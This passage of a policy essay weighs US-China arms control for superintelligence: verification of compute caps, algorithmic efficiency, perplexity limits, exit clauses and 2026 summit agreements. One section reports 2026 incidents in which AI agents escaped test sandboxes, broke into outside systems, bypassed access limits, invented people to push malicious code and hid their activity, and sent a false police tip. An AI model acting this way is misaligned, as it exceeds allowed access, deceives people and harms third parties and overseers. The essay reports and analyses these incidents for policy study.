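| 45% | 9 | More than 50% |
| 60% | 12 | Racing is better even if it is certain |

The comparison with germ weapons holds only for leaders who expect to lose control of a superintelligence. One that obeyed its owner would be the most useful weapon ever built, whereas even a germ weapon that worked perfectly would have added little to the American arsenal. Officials in 1969 could also consult field trials of germ weapons, but nobody can test control of a superintelligence before one exists.

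Even a controlled superintelligence might harm the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people controlling it would gain the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. That should worry a legislature or an army, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be in control.

### Do leaders expect to keep control?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. It is hardest to sustain when the two sides are nearly level, because each can hope to get ahead by cutting corners.

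In the model, leaders' beliefs about the danger matter, whatever the real danger may be. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what leaders believe. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe.

In 2026 the most powerful people mostly sounded confident. In September Trump said the United States was leading China "and will continue to do so." A *New York Times* headline that week, which Rendall and colleagues cite, reported him as saying that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Leading technologists sounded more worried in a July warning, which Kimball quotes,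 that they might be close to automating AI research and that this could take AI beyond human understanding or control.

Trump's June memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which treats control as a standard that suppliers can meet. The memorandum covers systems that agencies will soon use, so it doesn't show what officials expect of a superintelligence, and they may be more pessimistic in private. But on the public evidence, the American government is nearer the bottom of the table above than the top.

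### What would a state fall back on?

States that accepted earlier limits usually had another way to meet the same need. A state that gave up letting machines launch nuclear weapons would still have officers to launch them, and one that gave up autonomous weapons would still have weapons with human operators. A state that gave up superintelligence would still have the AI it already uses.

Under a cap on more advanced AI, existing models would be a better substitute than they may seem. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly armed forces adopt a technology, rather than on who fields the most advanced version first. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for showing what its main AI projects could do, so it could probably still gain a great deal from existing models. Lamberth and Scharre add that weapons can be easier to ban before armed forces depend on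 them, and nobody depends on superintelligence yet. A cap would reduce future growth, and would do so more the closer it was to today's systems.

Existing AI is a good substitute only if the rival stops too. A state that cheated and built superintelligence might use it to find its enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether this is possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others reply that people cannot predict what something so much more intelligent could do.

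When the United States gave up germ weapons, it could accept the risk of Soviet cheating because it still had nuclear weapons. An American president could reason the same way about superintelligence only if he agreed with Fearon.

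## Could compliance with a limit on advanced AI be checked?

A president who thought a secret superintelligence could defeat the nuclear deterrent would want to detect a rival's project before it was finished. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance raising this worry when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing its most advanced AI work. Vance said he didn't know and asked, if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

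Inspectors could start counting AI chips fairly soon. They would need tools that engineers haven't finished in order to prove what the chips are doing without exposing secrets. The computing power a cheater needs also keeps falling, which may be the hardest problem.

### What shows from outside

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips that run for months. They measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of operations it takes. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take about 32,000 chips three months. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts. A state would have trouble hiding that many chips and that much power use in one building.

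*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. A state might divide those 32,000 chips among six or seven halls of about 5,000 each, none of which would look unusual.

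Algorithms and models are much harder to track. A researcher can carry a better training method in her head, and a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto a few storage drives. It is also hard to tell what a computation is for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish these two uses if a government was trying to disguise them. AI chips are therefore convertible, as airliners were in the 1930s, and fall clearly within what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

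### Three proposals for checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state had described its declared computations accurately and that it hadn't left any out, either at known data centers or at hidden ones. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could do both tasks if fully developed.

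| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | Somebody has to build the sensors and the trusted computers |
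| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in private | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that, without much more research and testing, states could probably get around the three technical layers. The other three need little preparation, but they all depend on people willing to talk or on stolen information. Western agencies badly underestimated even the huge Soviet germ weapons program, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people.

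Scher and Thiergart emphasize physical access more, which they think can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately. They could then rule out a large training run through "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The time left unverified must be too short for a forbidden run.

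Checking compliance gets much harder as the limit gets lower. Suppose a data center has 50,000 H100s and inspectors check a period of 90 days. They have to account for about 36 percent of the chips' time to rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, and more than 99 percent to rule out a run of 10²⁴.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea may be to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data required by a training run split across groups. Inspectors would need access to the cables to check this, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

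In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

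| Proposal | What states declare | What inspectors check | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large computations, with the models, data and code used | Chips, network traffic, power use and staff | Secure chips, network taps, sensors and trusted computers | Little for checks that rely on staff; technical checks wait on research |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are and what they did | Data centers and samples of declared work | Tamper-proof monitors and data centers both sides trust | None for visits; under two years for one monitoring device; years for most other methods |
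| Scher and colleagues | Chips, and training runs above 10²² operations | Chips, with constant physical access, and researchers | Tamper-resistant controls on chips | Inspectors could start first, and on-chip controls would later reduce their visits |

A more optimistic article, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that inspectors could already make a secret training run extremely difficult using fairly simple methods. It compares the cheater to a pilot trying to take off unseen by air traffic control. The comparison works for data centers that inspectors know about, but not for undeclared ones, which nobody would be monitoring. The article also suggests that inspectors could have AI agents search a company's files for violations. That might work very well, but it would expose almost everything the company wanted to protect.

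### How often inspectors would have to look

In Coe and Vaynman's model, advanced AI is a hard case for arms control, because a cheater could succeed in the months a training run takes, and a superintelligence might be worth nearly everything the two sides are competing for.

In the made-up numbers used earlier, the whole future is worth 10. Suppose that a year of cheating has a 40 percent chance of producing a system that leaves the cheater better off by 9. If the rival checks only once a year, even certain detection won't deter the cheater, who is too likely to finish before the check. If the rival can check and respond about every 18 days, the cheater has only a 2.5 percent chance of finishing between checks. A 9 percent chance of detection at each check is then enough to deter cheating, and gives about an 84 percent chance of detection over a year.

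So continuous monitoring could make a deal possible where annual visits could not. But the model doesn't account for the possibility that a government could finish a dangerous AI system in secret, as it could with a germ weapon. The rival would also need a response that takes effect within weeks. Under the INF Treaty, years of American pressure never made Russia give up the disputed missile.

Closer monitoring would expose more secrets. A data center may hold model weights that a rival would want to steal, along with customers' records and military work. An inspector who could read military work as it ran, such as the ranking of targets in Iran, might learn the targets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

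Baker and colleagues propose that machines analyze the data confidentially and report only whether a state is complying. The sensor at Votkinsk similarly measured a missile without revealing how the missile worked. But the AI version would be far more complicated, and a hidden flaw could leak a model or help a cheater fake compliance. Either China or the United States might also have to trust chips designed in the other country. Baker and colleagues have plausible ideas for solving each of these problems, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

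### The same computing buys more each year

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, researchers combine the trend in models' capabilities with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from software.

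The table shows what a sixfold annual improvement would do to a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations.

| Years after the cap | What 10²⁶ operations are worth at the original efficiency | Operations needed to match the original 10²⁶ | H100s needed to do that in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

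After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. A cheater could match the original limit with about 900 chips, which might fit in an ordinary office building. SALT I had a similar weakness, since it capped launchers but not warheads.

Governments could lower the cap every year, but to keep pace with better algorithms, it would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations in about two and a half years. Over the same period, a training run of 10²² operations, which Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would become as useful as a run of 10²⁴, which they would ban. They therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, and to enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Those restrictions would be about as hard to verify as the ban on germ weapons.

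The sixfold rate may not continue under an agreement, because developers achieved it while they were free to experiment with ever more computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A cheater with 900 chips might therefore get less than the full benefit. But AI now does a growing share of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size.

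A cap of 10²⁶ training FLOPs would already miss many of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

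*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less computing than the planners assumed, some of those clusters may be too small for inspectors to notice. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and that the strongest ones may have used more computing. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. If he is right, a cap would still restrict developers somewhat, but the table suggests it wouldn't do so for long.

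### Measuring the model instead of the computing

A limit on what a model can do would not have this loophole, if someone could measure that ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each word fragment that came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

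GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, on a collection of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Under his proposal, laboratories would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

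OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on 30 November. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes her in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds it useful but points out that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, OpenAI's models became far more capable despite little progress in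 pretraining.

Kaplan makes the same objection with figures from Anthropic's own index of capabilities, on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 was trained with much more reinforcement learning and scores far higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Kaplan also objects that developers could change their loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test. He warns that if governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." Earlier limits also shifted effort toward what they still allowed, as when the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground.

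Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems better than relying on a single measure, but negotiators would have to agree on more definitions. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories.

Two rival governments would have more trouble with any of these measures than two American companies. Each company currently tests its models on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. A treaty would need a shared test that neither side had trained on, and inspectors would have to know they were testing the rival's real model and not a weaker copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Perplexity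 is closer than computing to what governments care about, but it is harder for an outsider to check, and it can't reveal a model that a state never declares.

### When the limit should end

A government might accept a limit more readily if it knew how the limit would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. None of them specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

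Finke considers several conditions for raising a cap on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its judgment.

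Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke recognizes that models would keep improving under the cap. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would increase almost 7,800-fold in five years, so the members would need to revise the cap long before the first term ended.

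Finke would let a member threatened by extraordinary events withdraw after four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead.

But a member that left would already have its chips and buildings. It could switch them to training as soon as the notice period ended, and with 32,000 H100s it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in another three months. The remaining members would have about seven months to respond, or less if the departing member had cheated during the notice period. A longer notice period would protect them better but leave all members more exposed to a country outside the agreement.

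If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That precedent doesn't support him very well, since any member could end the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan did.

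## Has AI produced the shared trauma or the stalemate that preceded earlier treaties?

Finke makes the demanding assumption that governments willing to limit AI would fear it about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2026 several AI systems did things that alarmed their developers and came to the White House's attention, but none forced a president to consider odds like that.

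### What went wrong in 2026

In July an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment of a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). According to Alspach (2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*), OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot" to the world.

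On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. Its staff had given agents a hacking challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

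AISI's researchers then replayed the episode in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

Anthropic also searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August.

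In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases. Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have and worked around access restrictions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide that began "I may have information regarding this case," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The news agency IANS wrote that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies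 to secure their systems.

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, which required a pause under its own rules. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

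### Closer to fallout than to Cuba

The incidents of 2026 partly amount to a shared trauma, because they are public and AISI expects such behavior could become more common. But they did little harm, and it is hard to call any of them a near-disaster.

The closest historical match to AISI's test may be the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which also went further than the testers expected and reached people who had nothing to do with it. But Castle Bravo's fallout contributed to a man's death, while the worst episode in AISI's test failed because a software maintainer said no. Even after Castle Bravo, the partial test ban took another nine years.

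The Cuban missile crisis was different because Kennedy and Khrushchev had to make the decisions themselves, within days, while the world watched. The AI incidents required decisions only from companies and testers, who mostly responded by fixing their tests and whose pauses lasted about two weeks or less.

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That concern could help a president who wanted a treaty, as fear of fallout helped Kennedy in the Senate. But the poll is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because people who think AI is moving too fast may still not want their own country to slow down while China continues.

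There is also little evidence that the alarm is shared. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data are sparse for most other countries. All the incidents described here involved American models. Chinese officials may see them as a sign of a danger that their own laboratories will soon face, or simply as American carelessness.

Unlike the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, AI developers have published many of their own failures, and some of the strongest warnings come from inside the industry. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier." *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

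This candor has also made people suspicious. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the AISI incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks it is fair to ask whether companies are protecting their own interests when they want to slow a race they are leading. But she finds that suspicion much harder to sustain after the events of 2026. The AISI case supports her, since a government institute found and reported the incidents.

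### Would a worse accident help?

It is tempting to think that a serious AI accident would finally bring governments to the table. It might do the opposite.

If an AI agent disabled a country's hospitals by mistake, defense ministries would learn that a similar agent could do it on purpose. Some might want one of their own, as Truman wanted the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

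Governments might also mistake an accident for an attack. The agent in AISI's test used false identities and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A government that found a foreign agent behaving like this in its networks would have trouble believing that nobody had sent it, and would then fear the rival rather than the technology.

Even if everyone agreed on the cause, the country that suffered the accident might be the only one to slow down. Wagman points out that the United States could lose a strategic advantage if its laboratories held back and China's didn't, and that China faces the same problem. Officials who expected this might respond to an accident by making AI development more secretive, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

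The Cuban missile crisis did make Khrushchev more willing to bargain, and Iraq's gas attacks strengthened the case for inspectors in the chemical weapons treaty. In both cases, diplomats were already working on an agreement when the shock came. Researchers have drafted agreements on AI, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a draft. If a shock came tomorrow, they would probably be less prepared than Washington and Moscow were in 1962.

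Wagman's proposal would address part of this problem. She wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development they would slow or stop if those signs appeared. This seems more realistic than negotiating during an emergency. But each government would need to see the warning signs inside the other's laboratories, so the proposal would still involve the trade-off between transparency and security.

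### A seven-month lead

Finke, citing an estimate by Emberson, puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. A stalemate depends on what governments expect, and both governments still seem to expect to gain from building more, even though China could match anything the United States built within a year. Trump has said that the United States will stay ahead. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's latest five-year plan, in which AI is central, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development."

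The United States is also trying to widen the gap. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without having to import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips abroad.

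A rough calculation shows why chips matter so much to the size of the lead. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they become about 2.8 times as efficient in seven months. If the seven-month American lead came entirely from better algorithms, China could make up for it by using about 2.8 times as much computing power. The chip rule makes that extra computing power harder to get.

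A government that is ahead may want a freeze to stay ahead, as Eisenhower did in 1958. But if it expects its lead to grow, it can get better terms by waiting. A cap on training compute would also fail to preserve the American lead, because China could keep adding chips until it reached the cap too. The United States would give up the lead in compute that its export controls are meant to protect, and its remaining advantage would be in algorithms, which are hard to keep secret.

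China might want a limit soon if it expected to fall further behind. If it expected to build enough good chips of its own, it too would have reason to wait. Both governments could then expect to gain an advantage by waiting, which is nearly the opposite of a stalemate, although at least one of them would have to be wrong.

The size of the lead also affects which agreements are possible. Finke expects that a larger gap would let the United States insist that any easing of the limits closely track the real danger, even if this were harder to verify, if its main aim were to reduce that danger. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that a smaller gap wouldn't necessarily make agreement easier. Countries with equal AI programs may each be one discovery away from pulling ahead, whereas countries with equal missile forces could reach a point where neither would gain anything from another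 hundred missiles.

### Could threats of sabotage create a deadlock?

Even if AI allowed one side to win, the race could be deadlocked if that side's rival was able and willing to stop it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

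Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state made a bid for sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project before it was finished, covertly if they could and openly if they had to. Because large data centers are hard to hide and easy to disrupt, each government should expect its own bid to fail, and so have less reason to make one. They think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, and that companies build large data centers far from cities.

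In Coe and Vaynman's model, sabotage would be one of the burdensome steps a state can take when it has no deal. Both sides could find a deal more attractive if they expected damage from sabotage and retaliation without one. But this argument, like McNamara's case against missile defenses, depends on predicting what the rival will do.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state with missiles hidden at sea can wait until it is sure it has been attacked and then retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival builds superintelligence. AI improves in many small steps, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one is the last before superintelligence. As algorithms improve, the decisive work may also need fewer chips and become easier to hide. A state that waits too long could lose everything, so it has a reason to strike early on weak evidence,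 which could make war more likely in a crisis.

Sabotage might also achieve little, because a developer could keep copies of its work elsewhere and start again after a delay. A government may doubt that its rival would dare to attack, because the target could belong to a nuclear power and the same buildings may serve banks and hospitals. An attack could therefore start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

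Supporters can reasonably reply that deterrence needs only some doubt in the other side's mind, and that nuclear threats were never entirely believable either. But the doubt has to be strong enough to change what governments do. Companies in the United States and China are still spending huge sums on large, exposed data centers, with their governments' encouragement. So far there is little sign that either government expects sabotage to stop these projects.

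### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Concern about catastrophic risks at least moved AI to the top of the diplomatic agenda before Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

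Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

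The table compares these points with an earlier promise by Xi and President Joe Biden.

| Point | Date | Written or only said |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Written in the White House account |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November | September 2026 | Written in the White House account; Beijing wrote that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
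| A channel for reporting incidents | September 2026 | Written in the White House account |
| AI must stay under human control | September and November 2026 | Written in the Chinese accounts |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 2026 | Announced without details |
| Humans take part in all military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | Only said, by Bessent |

The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account of the meeting still called it AI.

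Bessent's version of the military promise would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak word, because an officer who approves targets that software has found and ranked is involved in the decision. The promise therefore might not have changed much about the American air campaign in Iran. It would matter more for autonomous weapons, if the two governments ever wrote it down and defined it.

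The incident channel is also modest. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) writes that by several accounts it is an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. Yang objects that it is modeled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which suited weapons that a few governments kept in known places under military command, whereas companies and users all over the world have AI models. This criticism seems right for misuse and accidents among ordinary users, but a direct line could still help if one government's AI agent turned up in the other's networks and both had to decide quickly whether it was an attack.

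Lonergan sees these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She doesn't count them as arms control, because they wouldn't limit either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and nobody would enforce or verify them. Under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, a channel that made accidental war less likely would count as arms control. It still wouldn't be restraint, because neither side has agreed to limit anything.

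A hotline can come shortly before a real limit. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963 and signed the test ban in August, but they had already been negotiating over nuclear testing for almost five years. In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
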